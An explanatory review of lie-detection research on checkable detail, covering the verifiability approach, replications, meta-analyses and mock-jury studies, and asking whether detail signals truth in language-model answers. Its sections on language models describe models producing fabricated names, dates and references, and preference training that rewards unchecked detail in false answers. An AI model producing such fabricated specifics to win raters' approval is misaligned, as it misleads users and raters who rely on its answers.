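# Checkable detail as a sign of truth: what lie-detection research found in people, and whether it holds for language models

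## Why liars are expected to avoid details that can be checked

Verbal lie detection is the branch of psychology that tries to tell true statements from false ones by what people say, rather than by their faces, voices or pulse. According to Vrij, Granhag and colleagues in *Verbal Lie Detection* (2022), it started in the late 1970s with counts of single words such as "I" or "never". Researchers have since moved on to studying how much detail a statement contains, what kind of detail it is, and whether anyone could check it. Detail also matters to people who read answers from language models, the programs behind chatbots, because these programs fluently produce names, dates, figures and references whether or not the answers are right.

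Suppose the police ask a man where he was between eight and nine last Tuesday evening, when someone broke into a warehouse, and he says he was in a café. In one version of his account, he sat with Marta Lind from his office, paid for both coffees by card at about ten past eight, and took the table under the security camera. In another, the coffee burnt his tongue, the room smelled of wet coats, a stranger kept laughing, and he sat thinking about a quarrel with his brother. Both versions are vivid and about the same length. An officer could check the first by calling Marta Lind, asking the bank for the card record and requesting the footage, but would have little way to check the details in the second.

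Marta Lind, the card payment and the camera are checkable details (called "verifiable details" in the research papers), which means someone else could confirm or refute them. Vrij and colleagues list the usual kinds: things a person did with a named companion or in front of a named witness, things a camera recorded, and things that left a trace, such as a phone call or a receipt. Under the coding rules in *The verifiability approach to deception detection*, by Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues (2021), even an unnamed cafeteria worker counts as a witness if the statement gives the place and time, because an investigator could then identify the worker. Coders count checkable details from the text alone, without contacting witnesses or obtaining receipts.

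### Real memories and imagined ones

The idea that detail is a sign of truth draws heavily on memory research. In 1981 the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye published a theory of how people distinguish memories of real events from memories of imagined ones, a process they named reality monitoring. People perceive a real event through their senses at a particular place and time, so their memory of it should include sights, sounds and smells, along with where and when it happened. An imagined event comes from a person's own thinking, so the memory of it should contain more traces of that thinking, such as someone's reasoning that they must have worn a coat because the night was cold.

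Johnson and Raye worked mostly with dull material such as word lists. Schooler, Gerhard and Loftus (1986), in *Qualities of the Unreal*, asked whether the difference also appears when people describe a more complicated scene to others. They showed 175 students slides of a road accident. For 90 students, one slide included a yield sign. The other 85 saw that slide without the sign and later answered a question worded as if it had been there. Twenty-one of the 85 then reported seeing the sign and described it. Only 19% of their descriptions mentioned its colour, shape or another visible property, compared with 41% of the descriptions by students who had seen it, and 29% mentioned the student's own thoughts, compared with 3%. Descriptions of the nonexistent sign were also longer, at about 25 words to 18, and about as likely to say where the sign was. The results therefore fit the theory on sensory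 detail but not on location, and treating longer descriptions as more truthful would have led to errors. Judges who read such descriptions without guidance did only slightly better than chance, but hints about what to look for helped them.

Nobody in this experiment had a reason to lie. The 21 students seem to have believed they had seen the sign, so the difference in their descriptions presumably came from their memory rather than a wish to deceive.

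Lie-detection researchers took up reality monitoring in the early 1990s. They treated a truthful account as a memory of something lived and a lie as a memory of something imagined, and they scored statements for sensory detail, place and time. The theory fits many lies only loosely, because liars often tell a mostly true story with a false part in it. Vrij and colleagues note that liars give fewer sensory and contextual details even then, which is hard to explain if the detail is missing only because the liar never lived the event. Nahari and Nisin point out in *Digging Further Into the Speech of Liars* (2019) that reality monitoring is a theory about memory and doesn't account for a liar's wish to be believed. A liar who thinks detailed stories sound true can add details, which makes a plain count of them less informative.

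### The liars' dilemma

Liars don't pad their stories freely because somebody might check them. People tend to believe detailed accounts, and liars appear to know this, so they have a reason to say a lot. But each false name or time gives an investigator something to follow up. Researchers call this conflict the liars' dilemma. Liars can resolve it by supplying plenty of detail that nobody can check. Verschuere and colleagues give the example of a smoker in a park who is startled by a rabbit, drops his last cigarette on the wet grass and swears, none of which an investigator could verify.

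In *Exploiting Liars' Verbal Strategies by Examining the Verifiability of Details*, Nahari, Vrij and Fisher (2014) used this reasoning to build a lie-detection method called the verifiability approach. They counted checkable and uncheckable details separately and predicted that liars would avoid the checkable ones where they could. Thirty-eight people wrote true or false accounts of a recent half hour, and the false accounts contained fewer checkable details. Most later studies have found the same, with a moderate difference on average. A second prediction, that liars would compensate with extra uncheckable details, has failed. Brennen and Magnussen report in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (2022) that liars give no more of these than truth tellers do.

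If liars do face this dilemma, investigators should be able to make it worse for them with an information protocol, an instruction to interviewees to include details that the investigator can check. An honest person can do this without the risk of being caught that a liar would face.

Nahari and Nisin drew two further predictions from the same reasoning. A sight or a smell becomes checkable only when the speaker ties it to a place and a time, so liars should mention the smell of wet coats but leave out the name of the café and the hour. Liars who mention another person should prefer "a friend" to "Marta Lind". An officer can still ask who the friend was, but leaving out the name gives the speaker some time and leeway, more for an acquaintance than for an uncle. Nobody had tested either prediction when they were published. Vrij and colleagues report early support for the one about place and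 time.

In *Lie prevalence, lie characteristics and strategies of self-reported good liars*, Verigin, Meijer and colleagues (2019) asked 194 online workers to rate their own skill at deceiving and then tick the strategies they used from a list of ten. Among the self-rated good liars, 52% ticked giving details that the other person cannot check, compared with 24% of the self-rated poor liars. The poor liars were more likely to tick vagueness and avoidance (55%, against 31% of the good liars). This fits the theory that liars avoid checkable details, but Verigin and colleagues compiled their list from earlier research on lying, including the founding paper on the verifiability approach, so participants did not have to come up with the strategy themselves. The study also didn't test whether the self-rated good liars were actually good at deceiving.

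In *The relationship between Japanese adults' age and self-reported verbal strategies when lying*, Tabata and Vrij (2023) asked 153 Japanese adults to describe in their own words how they made a lie convincing, without giving them a list to choose from. About a quarter (25.5%) mentioned giving as much detail as possible, and nearly as many (23.5%) mentioned saying as little as possible. Both sides of the dilemma appear in these answers, although different people may have settled on different sides without each liar feeling torn. Tabata and Vrij sorted the answers into thirteen strategies, and giving uncheckable details was not one of them. The most common strategy, at 32%, was to leave out incriminating details while saying more about the innocent parts of the story. So people readily mention the two opposing motives unprompted, but they mention the compromise of giving uncheckable details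 mainly when it is listed in a questionnaire.

Self-reports of this kind are a rough guide to what suspects do. *Do Suspects Use the Counter-Interrogation Strategies They Say They Use?* compared the stated strategies of 299 mock suspects with their behavior in the interview, and the two matched for only some strategies.

Experiments on behaviour provide firmer evidence that liars hold back on purpose. Vrij and colleagues describe one in which truth tellers and liars carried out the same mission. The liars were told to lie only about why they had done it, but the interviewer never asked why. They could have told the whole story truthfully, but they still gave fewer details than the truth tellers. In another experiment, the liars had to leave out one part of the mission and report the rest honestly. They gave fewer details about the honest part too. Those who said they had kept their stories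 simple tended to give fewer details.

### What the cue depends on

The argument from memory and the argument from strategy together rest on three conditions:

- The speaker has a memory of the event if the statement is true, and lacks one if it is false.
- Inventing detail takes effort.
- The speaker knows that the statement is false and fears that someone will check it.

True accounts can be more detailed than false ones even when only some of these conditions hold. The students who remembered a nonexistent sign had no reason to fear being checked, but they still gave less sensory detail. The liars in the mission experiments remembered everything they had done, but still withheld details.

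Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, can help show how far effort and fear together explain why liars avoid checkable details. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2022), in *Lie Detection*, modelled a suspect who knows whether he is guilty and a judge who does not. The suspect makes either a precise or a vague statement, and a false precise statement takes some effort to construct. The judge can check the statement, but checking lowers the judge's payoff. Checks are more reliable on precise statements than on vague ones. If a check exposes the suspect and the judge convicts him, he receives an extra penalty.

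Precision can prove innocence outright only if invention is so costly that no guilty suspect would ever attempt it. Short of that, the judge gains from hearing a precise statement only if checks would deter the guilty. A stripped-down version of the condition shows what this involves. Let B be the value of an acquittal to the guilty suspect, q the chance that a check exposes a false precise statement, F the extra penalty and c the effort of inventing. Suppose also that a vague statement leads straight to conviction. If the judge checked every precise statement, a guilty suspect would do better to stay vague whenever

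(1 − q)B < qF + c.

With B = 10, q = 0.6, F = 5 and c = 2, the left side is 4 and the right side is 5, so a precise lie is not worth telling. Without the effort and the penalty, the right side would be zero, and only a perfect check would deter anyone.

Ioannidis and colleagues show that when the condition fails, the judge does no better on average than by ruling on what was known before the suspect spoke. When it holds, innocent suspects are always precise, guilty ones are sometimes precise and sometimes vague, and the judge checks only occasionally. A precise statement then carries some information even when nobody checks it, because the possibility of a check deters some guilty suspects from being precise. As long as the condition holds, more reliable checks make guilty suspects lie less often, but heavier penalties do not, because the judge responds to them by checking less.

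### Language models and the people who rate them

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It writes an answer by making that prediction over and over. Developers usually adjust it afterwards with preference training, which means training it to produce the answers that raters prefer. Raters are people who score or compare model answers, whether for training, research or a public ranking. In a common version of preference training, raters choose the better of two answers to the same question, a second program learns to predict their choices, and the developer tunes the language model towards answers that the second program scores highly.

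Each of the three conditions is in doubt for a language model. One condition is memory, and a model that writes an alibi about being in a café last Tuesday has no event to recall, whether the alibi is true or false. Questions of fact are less clear. The date of a famous battle appears in the training text many times and the date of an obscure one perhaps once, and that difference might affect the model's answers.

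Effort looks like an even weaker reason for a language model to avoid checkable details. A model writes a nonexistent journal reference piece by piece, just as it writes a real one, and with about the same amount of computation, so c in the inequality above is close to zero.

As for fear of a check, a model that produces a wrong date need not be lying in the ordinary sense. It may be closer to the student who described a sign that was never there. And even where a model has information that conflicts with its own answer, a check can only deter a false statement if something follows from the check. In training, something can. A rater who looks up a reference, finds that it does not exist and marks the answer down is imposing a penalty of sorts. A rater who likes the look of references and does not open them will reward a fabricated specific just as much as a genuine one. (A fabricated specific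 is a precise name, number, date, quotation or reference that a model has produced and that is false or does not exist.)

### Whether detail goes with truth, and whether judges act as if it did

How people react to a detailed answer is a separate question from whether detail is a sign of truth. In the mid-twentieth century, the psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed a way to separate the two, now called the lens model. A judge cannot see directly whether a statement is true, so the judge forms a belief through cues such as length, confidence or detail. Cue validity is how strongly a cue goes with the statement being true. Cue use is how strongly the judge's belief depends on that cue.

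Researchers can express both the validity of a cue and a judge's use of it as correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the simplest case, where detail is the only cue and the judge's remaining errors are unrelated to the truth, the correlation between belief and truth is the product of the two. A validity of 0.3 and a use of 0.6 give 0.18, which is slightly better than guessing. If the validity is zero, the product is zero however much the judge relies on the cue, and if the validity is negative, the judges who rely on the cue most do worst.

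How well checkable detail indicates truth depends on what speakers remember, how hard they find it to invent details, and what they fear, but judges rely on it according to their own habits. A police officer may have learned from years of interviews that people who mention a named companion and a card receipt are mostly telling the truth. Trusting such details is then reasonable, at least with suspects. The officer may well also trust them in a language model's answer, where the reasons for doing so may not apply.

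The weakness at issue is giving weight to detail where detail does not go with truth, so that adding detail to a false answer makes people more likely to accept it. This would be one cause of overreliance, which means accepting a model's answer when it is wrong. To show that the weakness exists, researchers need evidence that detailed answers are no more often right than plain ones, and that people are more likely to believe a wrong answer when detail is added. Both are needed because relying on detail is sensible if detailed answers are more often right, and uninformative detail does no harm if people ignore it.

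In preference training, raters' trust in detail can also make detail a less reliable sign of truth. If raters favour detailed answers without checking the details, developers end up training models to add detail to false answers as well as true ones, which can reduce any validity the cue had to begin with. Police interviews don't have the same direct feedback, because an officer who is too easily convinced when a suspect names companions does not automatically cause the next suspect to name more.

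## Counting checkable details in true and false alibis

The verifiability approach began with a study by Nahari and colleagues, in which two coders counted the details in 38 true or false accounts of a recent half hour. Using only the number of checkable details, the researchers could correctly classify 79% of the writers as truthful or lying. They got 71% right using the ratio of checkable to uncheckable details, and 63% using the total number of details.

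With 38 writers, these percentages amount to 30, 27 and 24 people. The early case for separating checkable details from the rest therefore rested on a difference of six statements. The small sample also makes the 79% uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) of about 64% to 89%.

### How coders mark a statement

Coders read each statement twice. The first time, they mark every detail about what the writer did or perceived, where things and people were, and when or in what order things happened. Feelings and general background don't count. The second time, they decide which of the marked details are checkable.

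Suppose the man with the café alibi writes: "At ten past eight I paid by card for two coffees. I was still annoyed about work. Marta Lind and I sat by the door. Afterwards I walked alone along the canal and heard a dog barking." A coder might mark it like this:

| Part of the statement | Details | Checkable details |
|---|---|---|
| At ten past eight I paid by card for two coffees | 3 (time, payment, coffees) | 3, through the card record |
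| I was still annoyed about work | 0 (a feeling) | 0 |
| Marta Lind and I sat by the door | 3 (companion, action, place) | 3, through Marta Lind |
| Afterwards I walked alone along the canal | 3 (order, action, place) | 0 |
| and heard a dog barking | 1 (sound) | 0 |

That makes ten details, six checkable and four not. The ratio of checkable to uncheckable details is 1.5. Most papers since 2014 have instead used the percentage of details that are checkable, which here is 60%.

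Coders count even small details separately. In an example from Verschuere and colleagues, a participant who ordered a tempeh sandwich in an unfamiliar cafeteria got one detail for the tempeh, another for the sandwich, and none for feeling overwhelmed by the place. Coders who share a set of rules can still agree closely. After two hours of training, the two coders in that study reached an agreement of 0.93 on the number of checkable details, where 1 is perfect.

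A story can have a high count but give an investigator few separate ways to check it. In *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners*, Vrij, Fisher and Leal (2022) count nine checkable details in a single sentence about shopping for trousers and shoes with a friend called Fred, but all nine depend on Fred. Coders also work only from the text, so a false claim to have met Marta Lind adds as many checkable details to the count as a true one.

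### Telling suspects about the method

Suspects who know how a lie-detection method works can often beat it. Nahari, Vrij and Fisher, in *The verifiability approach* (2014), tested whether this is true of counting checkable details, using a staged crime on a university campus. Forty-four liars stole an exam while 43 truth tellers went about their ordinary business. Everyone then wrote a statement claiming to have done only ordinary things. Before they wrote, the experimenters told half of them that someone would check whether their details were verifiable, a warning later called the information protocol. The warning led truth tellers, but not liars, to give more checkable details.

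Among the people who had received the warning, truth tellers averaged 17.9 checkable details and liars 7.0. Psychologists usually express a gap like this as an effect size d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. Here a gap of 10.8 details and a standard deviation of about 9.5 give d = 1.14. Verschuere and colleagues point out that effects this large are rare for a single cue and mostly come from cues that few researchers have studied.

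A review had found 13 published reports on the method, all with at least one of its three inventors as an author, so the method needed an outside test. Results ranged from no difference to d = 1.22. Verschuere and colleagues therefore repeated the stolen-exam experiment in Amsterdam, using only the version with the warning because they expected the largest difference there. They publicly registered their predictions, coding rules and analyses before collecting data, which kept them from adjusting them to fit the results. Their team was independent of the inventors, although Verschuere had long worked with two of them on other research.

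The 34 liars stole and copied a statistics exam, while the 38 truth tellers spent 15 minutes on ordinary campus activities. An experimenter then accused each participant of the theft, explained what checkable details are, and said that an interviewer would look for them. Anyone the interviewer believed would enter a draw for €35. Participants had ten minutes to prepare, then wrote their statements by hand for an interviewer who didn't know who was guilty.

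Truth tellers again gave more checkable details, averaging 7.2 against 3.8 for liars. This supported the main prediction, but the effect size was a modest 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.98), less than half the original. One truthful writer gave 43 checkable details. Without that statement, the effect size falls to 0.46 and the lower end of the interval falls just below zero.

The gap may have been smaller because truth tellers had only a quarter of an hour to report on, compared with half an hour in the original, although the Dutch statements were no shorter than the Israeli ones. Successful repeats of social science experiments also tend to find only about half the original effect. Participants may also have doubted the threat of a check, since only 33 of the 72 thought it likely that anyone would check their details. Liars who expect no check have little reason to avoid giving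 checkable details. The difference was somewhat larger among those 33 (d = 0.64), but the group is too small to tell whether their belief in the check was the reason.

### Does checkability add anything to plain detail?

In the replication, a count of all details, checkable or not, also separated truth tellers from liars better (d = 0.80) than a count of checkable details alone. Verschuere and colleagues then obtained the data from the original stolen-exam experiment and found the same pattern (d = 1.56 for all details, 1.14 for checkable ones). In the half-hour experiment, by contrast, checkable details did much better than the total. Verschuere and colleagues argue that if the simpler count works at least as well, researchers should prefer it until someone shows that sorting details by checkability improves on it.

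Vrij, Fisher and Leal accept that total detail seems to be the best single verbal cue in experiments, but they think it is unsuitable for catching liars. They give two reasons. Nobody can count details while conducting an interview, and a liar who learns that investigators look for detail can supply more of it, although supplying more checkable detail is riskier.

The second reason seems right, but the stolen-exam experiments can't settle it. Nobody told those liars that the amount of detail would count in their favour, so the results show only that total detail works well on liars who aren't trying to beat it. In a fair test, researchers would tell some liars about one measure and some about the other, then compare how well each measure still detected the liars who knew about it.

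### What half a standard deviation is worth

Two meta-analyses from 2021 found that truth tellers gave more checkable details than liars. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (Verschuere, Bogaard and Meijer, 2021) combined 28 comparisons and found an average d of 0.49, with a confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.74. *The Verifiability Approach* (Palena, Caso and colleagues, 2021) combined 20 comparisons covering 1,532 people and found a g of 0.42, where g is d corrected for small samples. Two of the method's inventors, Vrij and Nahari, worked on this second analysis. For the share of details that were checkable, both analyses found an effect of 0.49. They presumably share many of the same experiments, so their agreement shows that the result doesn't depend much on who does the pooling, but it doesn't amount to two independent confirmations.

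Neither team found that liars make up for missing checkable details with extra uncheckable ones. The summary by Verschuere, Bogaard and Meijer is confusing on this point. It gives an effect of −0.31, which falls outside the reported confidence interval of −0.02 to 0.64, and the middle of that interval is +0.31.

The minus sign probably comes from the direction of the prediction. If a team predicts that liars will give more uncheckable details but truth tellers give more, the result counts as negative. The Amsterdam replication contains the same mismatch, in an analysis that leaves out one very detailed statement (−0.31, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.77). Truth tellers in that study gave more uncheckable details on average than liars, with or without that statement, so the direction is clear. The pooled figure most likely also means that truth tellers gave slightly more, but the estimate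 is too uncertain to count as a real difference.

To see what d = 0.49 means in practice, suppose that the counts for true and for false statements each follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, that both curves have the same spread, and that their centres lie 0.49 standard deviations apart. Pick one true and one false statement at random. The chance that the true one has more checkable details is

Φ(0.49 / √2) ≈ 0.64,

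where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x.

An investigator usually has only one statement, though, and has to compare it with some cut-off. If true and false statements are equally common, the best cut-off lies halfway between the two averages, and the share it sorts correctly is

Φ(0.49 / 2) ≈ 0.60.

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. By the same formula, the 79% accuracy in the half-hour experiment would correspond to a d of about 1.6, more than three times the pooled average.

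These percentages are approximate because real counts are skewed. In the Amsterdam replication, the standard deviation among truth tellers (8.4) was larger than their average (7.2), as happens when most people give few checkable details and a handful give a great many.

A d of 0.49 corresponds to a cue validity, expressed as a correlation, of about 0.24 when true and false statements are equally common. Investigators may find the likelihood ratio more useful, which is how many times more often a sign appears with true statements than with false ones. About 60% of true statements score above a cut-off halfway between the two groups' averages, compared with 40% of false ones, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.5.

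That is weak evidence. Suppose 80 out of 100 people the police question are telling the truth. If a statement is above the cut-off, the chance that it is true rises from 80% to about 86%. If it is below, the chance falls only to about 73%, so an officer who treated every such statement as a lie would be wrong nearly three times out of four.

### No agreed cut-off

This calculation assumes that the officer knows where the cut-off is, but according to Vrij, Fisher and Leal, no such decision rules exist. The two stolen-exam experiments show how hard it would be to set one. Liars in the original averaged 7.0 checkable details, while truth tellers in the Amsterdam replication averaged 7.2. A cut-off halfway between the two group averages in the original would have been about 12, well above the average for truth tellers in the replication. People also differ in how much they say, whether or not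 they are lying.

Researchers have tried to adjust for how talkative a person is by using the ratio of checkable to uncheckable details, or the checkable share. Both meta-analyses found that the share works about as well as the count on average. In the Amsterdam replication, however, neither version reliably separated the groups. The ratio differed slightly between them (d = 0.24), but the difference shrank to 0.15 when one extreme statement was removed.

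Vrij, Fisher and Leal suggest counting checkable sources instead of checkable details, so Fred would count once rather than nine times. An interviewer could do this while listening. *Fading Lies*, an experiment that applied the method after a delay, somewhat supports the idea, because truth tellers reported more checkable digital details and more checkable sources than liars. A count of sources still needs a cut-off.

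### Stakes and partly true stories

The gap between true and false statements varies widely between situations, which the pooled average doesn't show. Verschuere, Bogaard and Meijer found a substantially larger gap when the statement was a suspect's alibi, and a smaller one when participants had an incentive to appear credible. Palena and colleagues found that the gap also varied with the information protocol and with whether the statement described an event.

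The result on incentives is worrying for police work, because real suspects have far more to gain from being believed than a place in a €35 draw. They also have far more to lose if a check exposes them, which should have the opposite effect. Experiments can offer students money for a convincing lie but can't threaten them with prison for a failed one, so it is hard to say whether the gap between true and false alibis would be larger or smaller in real police interviews.

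Most lies outside the laboratory are also partly true. For *When lies are mostly truthful*, Loconte and Kleinberg (2025) asked more than a thousand people for a true account of something that had happened to them, such as a job interview or a car accident, and for another version with false parts worked in. Participants then marked the false parts. The typical deceptive version was about two-thirds true, and much of the false material came from the writer's own past. A language model trained on these statements told true versions from altered ones 64% of the time. Coders didn't count checkable details, so the study doesn't directly test the verifiability approach, but it shows how little the wording changes when most of a story is true.

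Such lies can contain many checkable details unrelated to the false part. A friend who gives a burglar a false alibi may really have spent the afternoon in the park, have the café receipt to prove it, and lie only in saying that the burglar was there too.

Vernham, Vrij and colleagues (2020), in *Applying the Verifiability Approach to Deception Detection in Alibi Witness Situations*, tested 59 pairs of friends. Truth-telling pairs went round a park together answering questions about it. In lying pairs, one friend did the park task alone while the other stole £20 from an office, and both then claimed to have been in the park. Coders counted two kinds of checkable detail, those that placed the friends together and those that placed only one of them in the park. Truth-telling pairs gave more details that placed them together than lying pairs did. Truth-telling pairs also gave more of these details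 in a later joint statement than in their individual ones, while lying pairs did not.

So the method can work on a partly true story if the investigator knows which part is in dispute. With an alibi, the investigator often does, because the question is whether the suspect was at the scene. If the false part could be anywhere, a total count of checkable details may mostly reflect the true parts.

### Feigned illness

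Malingering, which means faking or exaggerating illness for some gain, has been a difficult case. Other people can't witness pain or exhaustion, although they can witness a visit to a doctor. Ribatti, Lanciano and Curci (2026), in *Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach*, report that in earlier malingering studies the number of checkable details did not separate honest people from fakers. In one of those studies, malingerers who had been warned through the information protocol still invented false checkable details, and they wrote longer statements than the truth tellers.

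Ribatti and colleagues themselves got a very different result. They recruited 205 people who said they had had COVID-19 and 205 who said they had not. All of them wrote an email asking a doctor for a sick note, and the people who had never had the disease made up their illness. About half of each group received the information protocol first. Subtracting the checkable details from the total in each group gives the uncheckable ones:

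| Group | Checkable details | Uncheckable details |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, no protocol | 4.7 | 14.4 |
| Honest, with protocol | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| Malingering, no protocol | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| Malingering, with protocol | 2.3 | 12.6 |

Honest writers who received the protocol added only checkable details. Malingerers also wrote more, but added only uncheckable details. This is the behavior we would expect if people face the liars' dilemma, and few experiments have shown it so clearly. Even so, malingerers gave fewer uncheckable details than honest writers did. Without the protocol, the checkable share of details was nearly the same for malingerers (28%) and honest writers (27%), so in this experiment the share did not help tell them apart until the researchers asked for details they could check.

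With the protocol, the gap in checkable details was about four standard deviations, roughly eight times the pooled average. The set-up probably explains part of this. The instructions asked everyone for their medicines, contacts and activities during the illness, which honest writers could remember but malingerers had to invent. Malingerers had little reason to make that effort, because they weren't rewarded for being believed. The researchers also relied on participants' own reports of whether they had been infected, and nobody checked any of the details.

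Ribatti and colleagues suggest that their result differs from earlier ones because a COVID-19 infection is a distinct event, with a test date and a quarantine address, whereas long-term pain is not. That would fit the rest of the evidence, since Verschuere and colleagues note that the method has done best in criminal and insurance cases, where the speaker describes an event at a particular place and time. Researchers have also tried the method on airport passengers and on lies about work. But results from burglary alibis may not carry over to someone exaggerating a job history, which is largely about general duties and skills.

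### Arguing for claims one doesn't believe

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns people's accounts of their own lives. Details such as a companion, a card payment or a camera are checkable because they can show where someone was at a particular time. People mostly ask language models about other subjects, such as history, medicine or law, where the speaker's whereabouts don't matter.

Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected*, come closer to this kind of claim. They used statements that people commonly disagree about, such as whether camels store fat or water in their humps. In the more careful version of their experiment, each participant chose a statement they strongly believed, confirmed the choice and gave reasons for it. They then wrote one argument for the statement and one for its opposite, in random order. The researchers promised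 a bonus for convincing arguments and said the texts would appear in a public forum. They counted an argument as deceptive if its writer didn't believe it, whether or not it was factually correct. This version and an earlier, simpler one produced about 2,800 texts in German and English.

Software then measured features that earlier research had linked to lying, including length, vocabulary, hedging and words for time, place and the senses. None of these features was significantly related to deception in any of the three collections. Programs trained to spot the deceptive arguments did little better than chance. The same kinds of program scored well on some older collections, such as one of sincere and insincere opinions about issues like euthanasia, but the features linked to deception changed from one collection to the next. Velutharambath and colleagues suspect that the programs had learned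 quirks in how each collection was compiled.

The reasons for expecting liars to give less detail hardly apply to this task. Neither version of the camel argument requires remembering an event, and arguing for either the right or the wrong side takes some thought. Nobody loses anything if a reader checks the facts about camels.

The result does not show that checkable details are useless for judging factual claims. The software counted types of words, and nobody marked names, figures or references by hand. The researchers also told participants not to consult outside sources, which probably kept exact figures and references rare. Velutharambath and colleagues warn that the stakes were low and that persuasive writing may hide signs of lying that show up elsewhere.

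The experiment also concerns whether writers believe what they say, while someone who consults a language model mostly wants to know whether the answer is true. One participant believed that camels store water in their humps. For the deceptive half of the task, this participant wrote a clear and correct paragraph explaining that the humps hold fat and shrink as the camel uses it. Another participant with the same belief wrote a longer paragraph, sincere but incorrect, explaining how the stored water keeps camels alive in the desert.

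## Judges told to look only at how detailed a statement is

Trained coders who count details can tell true alibis from false ones somewhat better than chance. Jurors and police officers form an impression of a statement instead of counting its details, and the amount of detail may affect that impression even when it has little to do with the truth.

### Trivial details from eyewitnesses

Some of the clearest evidence that people believe detailed accounts without being told to look for detail comes from mock-jury experiments, in which volunteers read a summary of a court case and give a verdict. Bell and Loftus (1988), in *Degree of Detail of Eyewitness Testimony and Mock Juror Judgments*, used cases in which eyewitnesses contradicted each other. In a civil case about a car that hit a pedestrian, the relative detail of each side's account affected how credible jurors found the witnesses and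 how they divided the blame. In a robbery and murder case, how much detail the prosecution's witness gave affected judgments of guilt. Some jurors explained that a witness who gave more detail must have a better memory of the offender.

The two researchers followed this up in 1989 with details that had no bearing on the case. Bell's *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* describes an experiment in which a prosecution witness identified the defendant as the culprit and a defence witness said it was someone else. The culprit had dropped some shopping. In one version the defence witness mentioned only "a few store items", and in the other a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi. When the prosecution witness admitted not remembering the items, 47% of jurors convicted after the vague version and 6% after the detailed one. When nobody asked the prosecution witness about the items, the extra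 detail made no significant difference.

So the detail mattered only when it revealed a gap in the other witness's memory. Other experiments have given mixed results. In *Effects of Detail in Eyewitness Testimony on Decisions by Mock Jurors* (Heath, Grannemann and colleagues, 1997), 283 students read about a convenience-store robbery. They rated a witness more favourably for giving details if the opposing witness gave none, whether the details were about items people typically buy in such a shop or unusual ones. But Bell also reports four studies from 1994 in which minor details had no significant effect on how honest a speaker seemed.

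The jurors in these experiments were mostly judging memory, since a sincere eyewitness can still pick out the wrong person. Their reasoning resembles reality monitoring, but it may not work for identifying faces. In a 1981 study that Bell cites, witnesses who correctly identified the culprit remembered the surroundings less accurately than those who made a mistake. Jurors who trust a witness for remembering details such as the Milk Duds may therefore be trusting the one who identified the wrong person.

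### How much weight judges give to detail

Mock-jury experiments show that detail can sway people, but not how much it matters compared with the other things a judge notices. To measure this, Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, used Brunswik's lens model to combine results from 153 groups of speakers. They estimated how strongly each of 66 cues correlated with a speaker being judged deceptive. For 57 of the cues, they could compare this with how strongly the cue correlated with actual deception.

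Detail had a cue use of 0.37, meaning that more detailed statements were more likely to be believed. Its cue validity, or how closely it tracked whether statements were true, was 0.20. The 0.37 figure is rough because it comes from only five groups of speakers. If judges relied on detail alone, their accuracy would be about 0.07 (0.37 × 0.20), barely better than guessing.

Judges gave similar or greater weight to things that have little to do with honesty. Speakers with baby faces were believed more often, and the correlation was also 0.37. Seeming competent correlated most strongly with being believed (0.59), but hardly at all with telling the truth (0.02).

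Hartwig and Bond then split the overall accuracy of human judges into three parts:

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

The 0.21 is the correlation between judged and actual deception. Cues taken together predict actual deception with a correlation of 0.36 and judges' decisions with a correlation of 0.63. The remaining number measures how well the two sets of predictions agree. Hartwig and Bond could not measure it directly, so they divided 0.21 by both 0.36 and 0.63. This assumes that the parts of judged and actual deception that the cues don't explain are unrelated. Relaxing that assumption gives a figure between 0.73 and 0.86, which is still high.

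On these numbers, judges who used the available cues perfectly would reach an accuracy of only 0.36. If the cues predicted lies perfectly and judges used them as they do now, accuracy would be about 0.59. Hartwig and Bond concluded that people mostly use the right cues, but that the cues are weak. They recommended interview methods that make liars and truth tellers behave more differently, and expected little from teaching judges what to look for.

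### Rating detail instead of honesty

Redirecting judges helped much more in a later set of experiments than this conclusion would suggest. In *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) ran nine studies of a simple method, judging a statement by the best available cue and ignoring the rest. They chose detail as the cue, and in the early studies also tried checkability.

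The first three studies used 64 of the 72 handwritten alibis from the Amsterdam replication of the stolen-exam experiment. Each participant read 16 alibis, half of them true. One group rated how truthful each alibi was, from −100 to +100, using any cue they liked. Another group read a short definition of verifiability and rated only how verifiable each alibi was. Nobody told this group that any of the alibis were lies.

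In Study 1, with 39 undergraduates, the group judging truthfulness gave true and false alibis nearly the same ratings (d = 0.10), while the group judging checkability rated the true ones clearly higher (d = 0.89). Studies 2 and 3 repeated this online with 338 people and added a third group, which rated only how detailed each alibi was. The combined averages were:

| What participants rated | True alibis | False alibis | Effect size d |
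|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, by any cue | 27.1 | 25.4 | 0.06 |
| Detail only | 36.7 | 15.3 | 1.11 |
| Checkability only | 38.7 | 17.0 | 1.05 |

People who judged truthfulness had a financial incentive to be accurate and said they were motivated, but they did no better than chance. They also tended to believe the alibis, giving even the false ones an average rating well above zero.

In Study 2 alone, the unguided group did better than expected (d = 0.39), and its difference from the guided groups was not statistically significant. Verschuere and colleagues suspected the sample was too small, so they ran the study again with about twice as many people and merged the data, which they had not planned to do when they registered the studies.

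The effect size of 1.11 for untrained judges can't be compared directly with the pooled 0.49 for trained coders, because the two are on different scales. The coders' figure divides the gap between true and false statements by how much individual statements vary. The judges' figure uses each person's average ratings of eight true and eight false alibis, which smooths out much of that variation. It divides the average gap between those ratings by how much the gap varies from judge to judge. If the gaps follow a normal curve, a d of 1.11 means that about 87% of judges gave true alibis a higher average rating for detail. That percentage is not an estimate of how many alibis they would judge correctly.

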